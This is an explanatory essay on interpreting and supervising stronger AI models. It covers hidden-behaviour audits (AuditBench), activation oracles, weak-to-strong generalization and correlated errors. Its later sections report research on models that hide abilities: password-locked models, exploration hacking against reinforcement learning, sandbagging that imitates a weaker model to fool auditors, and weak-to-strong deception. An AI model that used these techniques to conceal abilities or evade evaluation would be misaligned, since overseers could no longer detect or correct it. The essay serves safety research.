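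An AI agent can start afresh each time. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using either a milder or a more effective method.

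The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and had one extra tool in most conditions. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool. Haiku 4.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 70B and probably more capable, so this isn't a weak-to-strong test either. It is still the most systematic comparison of tools so far.

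With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It has the target continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, which sometimes produces text that wouldn't come up in a conversation. A helper model, also Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 100 varied openings at a time for the target to continue. When the agent had to write its own openings, the success rate was about the same as with chat alone. The agent had the same access to the target in both cases, so the whole gain came from using that access better.

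The white-box tools included sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles, and steering, which adds a chosen direction to the target's activations while it writes. Their average effect depended on how the target had been trained:

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average effect of the white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
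| Example conversations | Milder | Almost none |
| Documents | More effective | Success fell by 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | More effective | Success fell by 3.8 points |

Access to internals clearly helped in some cases. One model, trained on documents, expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when specific laws came up. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With sparse autoencoder features, it saw that features related to regulation and criticism of government were active, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 audits. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two black-box tools. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits with a black-box tool that made the target write messages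 as if it were the user, because many of these imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic.

### When a good tool doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence when tested separately but didn't help the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible coding problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the listed tests. The autoencoder showed active features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. But the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

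Recognizing that a clue fits a known behaviour is much easier than thinking of the behaviour. Thinking of it would probably be even harder for a weaker interpreter. If our small model learned that a feature for "contradiction" was active at the end of the statement, it would still have to infer that the contradiction might be between the statement and the code. If it had already accepted the program's comments, it could easily look for a contradiction somewhere else.

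A tool can also make an interpreter less successful. One version of steering was meant to make the target more honest, but the steered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent investigated these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone. An interpreter that can't tell good readouts from bad ones may do better with no readouts at all.

The design of the experiment may have limited some of the white-box tools. The autoencoder and the oracle returned results from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose other texts to examine. A preference for Russia's interests might not show up in the activations until the conversation turns to foreign policy. An agent that could run its own experiments on the internals might do better. But the researchers had to filter the raw readouts heavily before the agent could use them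 at all, so more readouts might only confuse it further.

### Is the interpreter reading the activations or the text?

Suppose our small model has learned to read the large model's activations and reports that the large model considers the statement true. It may have used the activations only to recover the text of the program, and then judged the statement itself. In that case the comments have misled it just as if it had read the program directly, and its report reflects its own judgment rather than the large model's. Researchers call this text inversion, and it can make an interpreter seem to have learned something from the internals when it hasn't.

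*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* shows how serious the problem can be. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to read the original's activations and answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. Its accuracy averaged 64%, the same as that of an ordinary copy of Llama that read only the text.

They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. Its accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of question, was again about 64%. So the test couldn't show whether the first interpreter did more than reconstruct the text, and earlier work had used the same questions to show that interpreters like it succeed.

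To test this better, the researchers fine-tuned targets on facts about fictional people, so that the answers were in the target's weights but not in the text or the interpreter's own weights. When both the names and the facts were invented, the interpreter had zero accuracy on every kind of question. In a variant with realistic names and randomly reassigned facts, its answers matched the original, more stereotypical facts better than the reassigned facts the target had learned.

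The reverse case, where the interpreter had learned the invented facts and the target hadn't, is even more worrying. A faithful interpreter should have reported none of these facts, but this one named a person's supposed favourite food correctly 45% of the time, presenting information from its own training as if it came from the target.

More varied training reduces the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on their oracles, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open models, and the oracle built on Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompts contained only a person's name, so the oracles must have read at least some of the information from the activations. The low scores are hard to judge, since even a linear probe reached only about 25% on a related set of fictional people. Simple reconstruction also can't explain how the oracles found the secret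 words.

An oracle's answer can depend on the target's activations and still not describe what they represent. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations represent several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine those clues and draw the conclusion itself. Simple probes are less prone to this because they can't do much reasoning of their own. Bauer and colleagues found that the oracles they trained for narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them.

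Bauer and colleagues also built tests that are harder to pass by recovering text. One gives the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts and checks whether its answers change appropriately. They also trained a second model in the same way as the oracle, but on the text instead of the activations. It did about as well, although they ran this comparison only once and don't consider it strong evidence. The comparison would be hard to interpret even with more runs, because the second model was a copy of the target and could compute much the same activations from the text.

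A weaker interpreter would make this control more informative, even though the gap in ability is usually the main obstacle for such an interpreter. Our small model can't follow the long program, so a copy of it trained only on text should get the statement wrong. If the version that reads activations gets it right, the difference very probably comes from the large model's computation. The test would need many questions that the target answers correctly and the text-only copy doesn't, and training data that gives no other clue to the answers.

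### A counterpart to PGR

The performance gap recovered has no established counterpart for interpretation. One can define a similar quantity, which I will call the internals gain recovered (IGR):

IGR = (*W* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*)

*W* is the weaker interpreter's score with internals. As suggested at the start, the floor, *B*, is its score without internals, and the ceiling, *C*, is a much stronger interpreter's score with the same internals. The definition is my own, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose researchers have planted a belief in each of 100 large models. The weaker interpreter, a small model, identifies 40 of these beliefs by asking questions and 52 when it can also read activations. A much stronger interpreter with the same activations identifies 80. The IGR is (52 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 12/40, or 30%.

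The result depends heavily on the floor. If the small model could have identified 50 beliefs after the same training on text alone, the internals added only 2 of a possible 30, and the IGR falls to about 7%. If a better way of asking questions would have identified 58, the IGR is (52 − 58) / (80 − 58), or −27%. Similarly, the white-box tools in AuditBench looked useful in some cases until they were compared with the best black-box tool. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, if we take success in all 16 audits as the ceiling, sparse autoencoder features have an IGR of 7/15, or 47%, when the floor is chat alone, and −700% when the floor is the best black-box tool. Like PGR, the IGR becomes almost meaningless when the floor is close to the ceiling.

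The ceiling also has a problem, because a stronger interpreter is better at asking questions too. In the invented example, it might identify 70 beliefs without internals. The activations would then add only 10 to its score, slightly less than they add to the weaker interpreter's, even though the IGR is 30%. If it instead identified only 45 without internals, the activations would add 35, and the weaker interpreter would be missing most of what they offer. The IGR is 30% in both cases, so a study should report each interpreter's score with and without internals.

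## Do the weaker party's errors behave alike in the two setups?

The small model will sometimes mislabel a statement about a program and sometimes misread a feature. A student can end up better than its labels because training removes some of their errors. This works well when the errors look random to the student, but badly when they are systematic, meaning they follow a pattern the student can learn.

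### Why random errors wash out

Suppose the supervisor labels statements about programs with 70% accuracy. Suppose also that 11 of these statements have the same correct answer, and that they look so similar to the student that it has to treat them alike. Training pulls the student towards the more common label. If each label is wrong independently of the others, the majority is right whenever at least six labels are:

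P(majority right) = Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, *k*) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92

With 101 similar statements, the majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time.

Now suppose the supervisor is still 70% accurate, but is always right about some types of program and always wrong about others, such as those with misleading comments. For a type it misjudges, all 11 labels are wrong, so the majority is wrong and more labels don't help. If the labels for one type are instead right 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right only about 25% of the time. Taking the majority therefore makes the answers worse wherever the supervisor is usually, but not always, wrong.

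Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, treat a weak model's label as fixed by the input, so the model gets certain inputs wrong and its errors are not literally random. Whether these errors act like noise depends on which inputs the student treats as similar.

Their theory compares the wrongly labeled items *B* with the correctly labeled items *A*. Take any large enough group *U* of items in *B* that the student could get wrong together, and let *N*(*U*) be everything similar to them. The condition is

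P(*N*(*U*) | *A*) > *c* · P(*U* | *B*)

which means that the group's neighbours make up a large enough share of the correctly labeled items. If the student usually gives similar items the same answer, it can't copy the mistakes in *U* without also getting many of these neighbours wrong, and that would make it fit the labels worse overall.

Lang and colleagues give the example of a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn those two words and copy the rule exactly. A linear probe on a language model's representation of the whole review does better than the rule and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

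Even a good student can lose this advantage if it fits the labels too closely. *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most on the order of the square root of their disagreement. With unlimited weak labels and a perfect fit, the disagreement goes to zero, so the student is no better than its supervisor. If the supervisor's errors were random, more labels would keep helping.

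### Equal accuracy, different students

The accuracy of the labels therefore doesn't determine what a student will learn from them. Burns and colleagues tested this by making six sets of labels for each dataset, all with the same error rate. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For the others, they took the correct labels and flipped some of them:

- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
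- on the questions where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confident and correct

PGR differed greatly between the six sets. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real supervisor, they often improved at first and then began to learn its mistakes. When the errors were on the longest questions, students learned the mistakes much sooner, presumably because length is an easy pattern to learn.

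Another of their experiments separates the two kinds of error even more clearly. It used the same science questions as the experiment in which student probes barely improved on their supervisors. The researchers randomly flipped some of one supervisor's labels and trained a student on the result. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, so training had removed the added noise but kept the supervisor's own mistakes.

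Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study what this means for choosing between supervisors. They describe two cases where the supervisor's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These numbers could arise, for example, if the supervisor's error has two unrelated parts, with average squares of 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, it inherits that part and its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

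The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Li and Cai also prove that unlimited unlabeled data isn't always enough to identify the best supervisor. They construct two situations with the same inputs and weak labels, where a student trained on one supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor in the first situation and does worse than it in the second. A few correct labels can be enough to identify the best supervisor, and in their simplified setting the number needed depends on the number of supervisors, not on the student's complexity.

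### Will stronger models copy their supervisors?

Burns and colleagues measured copying by how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, they must share a wrong answer on at least 10% of questions, which is at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes. In the experiments, agreement after ordinary training was consistently high and often well above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some mistakes.

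Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, even without early stopping. In a few of the cases where the confidence loss worked best, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with its training labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting another model's mistakes from limited data.

Burns and colleagues doubt that this will last. Little in a large model's training teaches it how a particular small model goes wrong, but it has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say. If people then supply the labels, predicting what a person would answer will fit them perfectly, including the wrong ones. The paper calls this problem imitation saliency and warns that it may make today's results look too good.

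In an extreme version of the experiment, every question included a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence.

| Average PGR | Original questions | Supervisor's answer included |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but nearly all of the gain had disappeared. The setup is artificial, since real questions don't include the supervisor's answer, but it shows that weak-to-strong generalization depends heavily on the supervisor being hard to imitate.

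An interpreter that trains a probe on its own labels could likewise find a direction for "what the labeler would say" instead of one for the truth. An AI interpreter may have an advantage over a human one, because the target probably represents people's opinions more prominently than a small model's. But if reassuring comments mislead the small model just as they would a hurried human reader, a direction for "what most readers would think" would fit its labels well. No experiment described here tests this for interpreters.

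### How explanations go wrong

A yes-or-no label can only be right or wrong, but a written description can fail in more ways. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked descriptions of 50 features of Gemma 2 2B by hand, before building their agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written each description in one step from example texts. They judged that 19 of the 50, or 38%, failed:

| Problem | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|
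| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of words that missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks |
| About inputs when the feature concerns outputs | 7 | A description of the preceding text for a feature that predicts words related to applications |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | An 89-word list for a feature about times and dates in event announcements |
| False | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |

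The figure comes from one layer of one model, and the three unclear descriptions were technically correct. But the interpreter was much more capable than the target, so a weaker interpreter might do worse.

Most of these errors look systematic. An interpreter that sees only the texts that activate a feature tends to describe inputs, even when the feature is about what the target writes next. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they studied are like this, and that all current automated methods describe them wrongly. They also note that language models struggle to recognize patterns in individual letters, which explains the mistake about "u".

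Some bad explanations result from flaws in the features being explained, rather than the interpreter's mistakes. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers work out where a bad explanation came from. Sometimes the interpreter misses what the examples have in common, which may be a surface pattern, such as a word ending, or a contextual one, such as topic or tone. Other times the sparse autoencoder has produced a poor feature. The feature may respond to texts with nothing in common, or two features may split one concept arbitrarily, so that each responds to only some mathematical terms. Accurate descriptions of both features could still give a misleading picture of how the target represents mathematics. A low score doesn't show which of these problems caused it.

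An interpreter can also miss a finding altogether, as the AuditBench agent usually did when it could only chat with the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. Supervisors leave gaps too, but a student can fill them, just as the probe could judge reviews that contained neither "incredible" nor "horrible". Nothing fills a gap in an interpreter's report, and readers may take the omission to mean there was nothing to find.

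### What corrects a wrong explanation?

A wrong description usually goes undetected unless somebody tests it, typically by using it to predict activations on held-out text. This test can expose errors because it compares the predictions with the target's actual activations. If the description is "short substrings", the scorer should predict activity on many tokens where there is none.

Different versions of the test catch different errors. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), detection and fuzzing, which use existing text, give low scores to descriptions that are too narrow but can give high scores to slightly broad ones. Asking a model to write new text that should activate the feature gives low scores to descriptions that are too broad but not to slightly narrow ones. It therefore makes sense to use both kinds of test.

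Neither will catch a mistake that the explainer and the scorer share. Suppose a feature of the large model is active exactly when a statement about a program is false. The small model describes it as "statements that contradict the program's comments", and we test this description on 50 false statements and 50 true ones. If the comments are accurate for 45 statements in each group, a strong scorer would give this description 90% and the correct description, "false statements", 100%. But the small model can judge truth only by reading the comments. As the scorer, it makes the same predictions from both descriptions and gives both 90%.

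Our statement about deleting files is one of the cases that both descriptions get wrong, because it is false and the comments support it. The data show the feature active where the scorer predicted it wouldn't be. An interpreter that investigated such mismatches might discover its mistake. But real features are noisy, and the interpreter could easily dismiss ten mismatches in a hundred as noise.

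The worse description can even score higher. For one feature, a human expert wrote that it responds to parts of the phrases "so far", "thus far" and "to date". That description scored 59% on detection, while the description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless consider the expert's descriptions more accurate. An interpreter that keeps whichever description scores best would keep the incomplete one, much as a student trained to match its supervisor learns the supervisor's mistakes.

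There is some evidence that interpreters can improve on flawed training data. Li and colleagues found poor reference descriptions, including one that labeled a feature "technical terms" when it responded to phrases like "rather than" and "not". In some cases the trained interpreter's description was better than the reference. This resembles weak-to-strong generalization, with the flawed references as weak labels. But the researchers only checked descriptions that had scored zero, so this doesn't show how often interpreters correct errors in their references or copy them.

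### Do repeated runs share the same mistake?

If an interpreter's mistakes were independent from run to run, it could repeat its work and keep the most common answer. The available evidence suggests that the scores vary a lot between runs but the descriptions vary much less.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation:

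ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The second variance comes from scoring the same feature under different conditions. An ICC near 1 means the scores mostly reflect stable differences between features, and an ICC near 0 means they mostly reflect the procedure. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus. "Simulation" is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

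| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which example texts were drawn | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Which model wrote the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The choice of example texts should not matter, but it made most scores nearly useless for comparing individual features. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw of texts overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. This problem is not visible in averages. Pythia's mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four collections of text. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did, although researchers often use such scores to compare autoencoders.

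The descriptions stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot. Averaging over many draws should therefore produce a more reliable score, but the descriptions may all contain the same mistake. Their similarity doesn't prove this, since they could also all be right.

Using different models may not help much either, because their errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. By contrast, voting raised accuracy from 70% to 92% in the majority example, where errors were independent.

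Forecasting shows the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

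independent forecasters. For these three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring it above 1 / 0.77, or about 1.3.

Shared errors seem to be a worse problem among better models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of them among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. A varied group of weak interpreters might therefore make more independent errors than a group of strong ones, but several copies of one weak model probably would not. Both studies concern questions and forecasts, so applying their findings to descriptions of features is an inference.

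Agreement can't reveal an error that everyone shares. Suppose three supervisors estimate a quantity as 11, 12 and 13. Their errors are −1, 0 and 1 if the true value is 12, but 9, 10 and 11 if it is 2. The estimates are the same in both cases, which Li and Cai use to show why disagreement between supervisors reveals only how their errors differ. Kim and colleagues use agreement between three explainers as a sign of reliability, but they recognize that the explainers may share biases, so they also use three different scores and have human experts review a sample of the features.

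An experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggests that agreement can also be a poor way to choose weak labels. They trained students only on questions where two weak teachers gave the same answer. For the three largest Qwen3 students, this worked worse than choosing weak labels at random. The largest recovered 75% of the gain from correct labels, compared with 87% when the weak labels were chosen at random. Choosing by agreement did help the two larger OLMo 2 students. The teachers' shared mistakes could explain the failures, but so could a tendency for teachers to agree on easy questions that teach the student little.

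### Leaving out doubtful labels

A supervisor doesn't have to label everything. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust function, which predicts from the supervisor's activations whether a label is correct, is much better than agreement at selecting correct labels. In their multiple-choice experiments, a supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters was right on 52.6% of the test questions, but 98% of its selected labels were correct. On difficult competition maths, 69% of the selected labels were correct.

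Another approach is to ignore the supervisor when the student already knows the answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) train the strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. When this exceeds 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows the PGR for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters:

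| Supervisor | Method | Science | Reading | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary training | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 65% | 15% | 35% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | Ordinary training | 45% | 18% | 21% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | Confidence loss | 59% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion parameters | Selective | 71% | 41% | 45% |

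With the Qwen supervisor, removing the adjustment towards similar questions lowered PGR by about 3 to 7 points. That adjustment works like the vote among similar statements, so it should fail where the supervisor gives wrong labels for a whole type of question. Like the trust function, the method needs correct answers from other datasets, here to train the student to recognize which questions it can answer correctly.

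An interpreter that builds a probe could use these methods almost unchanged. Our small model could label only the statements it is likely to get right and leave the rest to the probe. It would need a better way to choose those statements than its own confidence, because it may be just as confident when misleading comments cause it to make errors. A trust function might help it choose, if researchers trained the function on programs with known behaviour.

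Abstaining helps less with written descriptions than with training labels. An interpreter that withholds its doubtful descriptions will make fewer false reports, but no student model will work out the missing ones. Listing the features it couldn't explain would at least let a person or a stronger model examine them.

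## What changes if the stronger model conceals what it knows?

So far, the large model has been hard to read only because it is more capable than the small one. It has had no reason to hide that our program deletes a file outside its folder. But a model could answer "true" while its computation represents the statement as false. In that case, whether a method still works depends partly on why the model gives the false answer.

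| The target | Why it might call our statement true | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Is indifferent to being studied | It imitates its supervisor or is mistaken | Nearly all experiments with weak labels, and most work on describing features |
| Has learned to withhold something | Researchers trained it to | Models with planted secrets, hidden behaviours or locked abilities |
| Withholds strategically | It has worked out that a false answer serves some goal of its own | Mostly tests of whether models can reason about doing this |

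The "quirky" models that Mallen and colleagues probed fall between the first two rows because they were trained to give Bob wrong answers but not to hide the truth from an investigator.

In the talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025) describes strategic withholding as AIs performing worse than they could if they tried their hardest. Researchers say a model is sandbagging when it conceals an ability, including when it was trained to do so.

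### The assumption behind weak-to-strong supervision

The alignment plan that Burns and colleagues build on weak-to-strong supervision assumes that pretrained models, which have had only their initial training, are not deceptively aligned. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because this serves some other goal. The researchers expect a pretrained model to be highly intelligent but not highly agentic, with no long-term goals and so nothing to gain from deceiving anyone. The plan is to draw out this model's abilities while it is still safe, then use them to create an aligned model that may be agentic. Burns and colleagues don't consider the assumption true by default and want researchers to test it.

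Weak labels can't show whether it holds. Suppose the small model labels 100 statements about short programs, all correctly, and 100 about long programs, 30 of them wrongly. A student that always reports what it represents, and represents every answer correctly, agrees with 170 of the 200 labels. Another student correctly reports what it represents about short programs but gives the small model's likely answer for long ones, and it agrees with all 200. Ordinary training favours the second student, whether it is concealing something or imitating.

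The methods that let a student disagree with its supervisor don't solve this either. The confidence loss would strengthen a deceptive answer as readily as an honest one. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their selective method might also be unreliable with deceptive students, since it depends on the strong model to show which questions it can answer.

An interpreter can't rely on the same assumption, because people mostly want to examine finished models, which have had much more training and may act as agents. If such a model had begun to conceal things during that training, the interpreter's job would include finding that out.

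### Do students deceive their supervisors?

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, report what they call weak-to-strong deception, in which a student behaves well where its supervisor can judge and badly where it can't. They looked for it by giving students two conflicting goals and checking where the students' performance suffered.

The main goal was to prefer harmless chatbot responses to harmful ones. The supervisors and students were four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models. There were 4,000 examples for training on correct labels, 4,000 for the supervisor to label and 4,000 for testing. One version of the conflict rewarded students for preferring the harmful response whenever they already favored it. The other also trained them on 4,000 examples about being helpful, which sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

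Yang and colleagues then compared each student with one trained on the same weak labels without a conflict. An answer counts as lost if the conflict turned it from right to wrong. The deception score is

DS = (lost answers that the strong model knows and the supervisor doesn't) / (all lost answers)

A model "knows" an answer if, after training on correct labels, it assigns the correct answer a probability of at least 0.75. If a conflict caused a student to lose 40 answers, and 10 of those were known only to the strong model, the score would be 0.25.

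All the scores were around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest supervisor. With the same supervisor, stronger students had higher scores. The pattern held when students saw only which response the supervisor preferred, without its probabilities, and in further tests with Mistral 7B and Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. Most students still outperformed their supervisors on harmlessness, so a good average can hide this problem.

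"Deception" is a strong word for these results. Yang and colleagues treat any positive score as a sign of deception because they expect a student to keep all the answers that it knows and its supervisor doesn't. But a student that lost answers at random would lose some of these too. Their better evidence is that, among stronger students, the score rose faster than the share of test questions that only the strong model knew. They take this to mean that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

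A simpler explanation, which the paper doesn't test, is that where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are less decisive or more often wrong, so the student's answers have less support and any competing goal can overturn them more easily. This doesn't require the student to have any idea of what its supervisor knows. Suppose the supervisor is unsure about 50 of 100 questions, and the lost answers are spread evenly over those 50. If the strong model knows 10 of those questions, the score is 10/50, or 0.2. If a stronger model knows 30, the score is 0.6. The score rises by 40 points, while the share of all questions that only the strong model knows rises by 20, from 10% to 30%.

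This would also explain the results when Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the deception. Training only on labels that were correct and confident didn't help, perhaps because it left the student with no labels where the supervisor was unsure. Bootstrapping through an intermediate model, which would presumably give better labels on those questions, lowered the scores somewhat. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes the phenomenon as strong models overfitting to noisy weak labels, which doesn't require intent either.

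Yang and colleagues express a similar doubt about students trained without a conflict. They couldn't tell whether active deception or wrong labels explained why these students also tended to go wrong where only the strong model knew the answer.

I would therefore count these students as indifferent. The finding still matters, because a supervisor that checks its student's work will miss mistakes in work it can't judge. In our example, a student under pressure to be agreeable might first stop giving correct answers about long programs, while the answers the small model can check stay the same.

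### Training a model that hides an ability

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The password lets researchers measure what the model can do. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, on programming, maths, explaining bugs in code and multiple-choice questions.

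Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance when the model had to write a long answer. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information.

For weak-to-strong supervision, the more relevant test used demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that weak-to-strong generalization explains the gain. On two of the four tasks, performance rose slightly after training on answers from the same model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

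So weak supervision can partly undo a model's training to withhold what it knows. A weak supervisor might do better by demonstrating only what it can get right. On maths, training on correct solutions to problems of one difficulty level restored performance at the other levels as well. Similarly, our small model could demonstrate correct judgements about short programs, which might get the large model to stop withholding its judgements about long ones.

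But those maths models hid their ability at every level of difficulty. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained a model on a kind of problem where it wasn't hiding anything, the training did little to unlock its ability on other kinds. A model that conceals only what its supervisor can't check would already be honest about short programs, so training it on more honest answers about them might change nothing. The success on maths doesn't cover this case, which is the hardest for supervision.

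Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities for other reasons. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, and its training may have made the hidden ability unusually salient. In a toy experiment, unlocking models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that learned to hide it later.

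Recovering an ability also doesn't mean the model has become more honest. In the forum post *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, researchers told a model in its system prompt to underperform and then tried to train this away. Performance recovered, but only because the training had made the model worse at following its system prompt in general.

Reinforcement learning gives a model more influence over its training, because the model learns from its own attempts. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) study whether a model could avoid learning something by never trying it. They trained models to underperform in this way, and the models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. Fine-tuning on harmless worked examples quickly brought the abilities back, because those examples are fixed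 in advance and the model can't avoid them.

This favours the usual form of weak-to-strong supervision, where the student learns from a fixed set of labeled examples. Newer versions don't always work that way. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses a weaker model trained for honesty to supervise a stronger model on the stronger model's own attempts at a task, and tests whether this reduces harmful actions and false reports when the stronger model is under pressure. If the student behaved well throughout such training and badly afterwards, its supervisor would have nothing to correct.

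Jang and colleagues also provide some of the little evidence on strategic withholding. They found that current frontier models can reason explicitly about limiting what they try in training if they have enough information about it. The models did so more often when they picked up this information from their surroundings than when the system prompt supplied it. The main thing still missing for strategic withholding seems to be a tendency to act on such reasoning.

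### An audit for deliberate underperformance

Even if training can remove sandbagging, an auditor may need to know whether a model was sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether sandbagging could be detected. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a blue team had to identify those two.

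Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The blue team could compare every model with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew to be honest.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak but was also suspicious of all three honest models, and it concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. Cedar was sandbagging too, but its mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model because it had learned to imitate one. One of the honest models was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team put the chance that this model was sandbagging at 95%, partly because the team expected a more capable model.

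Software agents that read the transcripts made similar mistakes. One agent took an honest model's score of 49.9% as a sign that the model was trying to seem neither too weak nor too strong. An interpreter that expects concealment can easily mistake ordinary errors for evidence of it.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models. For each task it tried, it fine-tuned the model on one correct solution by Claude Opus 4, then measured how much the model improved. Cedar improved so much on several tasks that the team now correctly identified it. The team also cleared one honest model but became less suspicious of Oak, so it judged only two of the five models correctly. The team had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues did that training after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

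This rise was much larger than the 13 points Oak gained from its password, so it probably included some ordinary learning. One honest model also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. But a single correct demonstration recovered both models' hidden abilities. The researchers therefore recommend this kind of training for removing sandbagging, though it isn't yet a reliable way to detect sandbagging.

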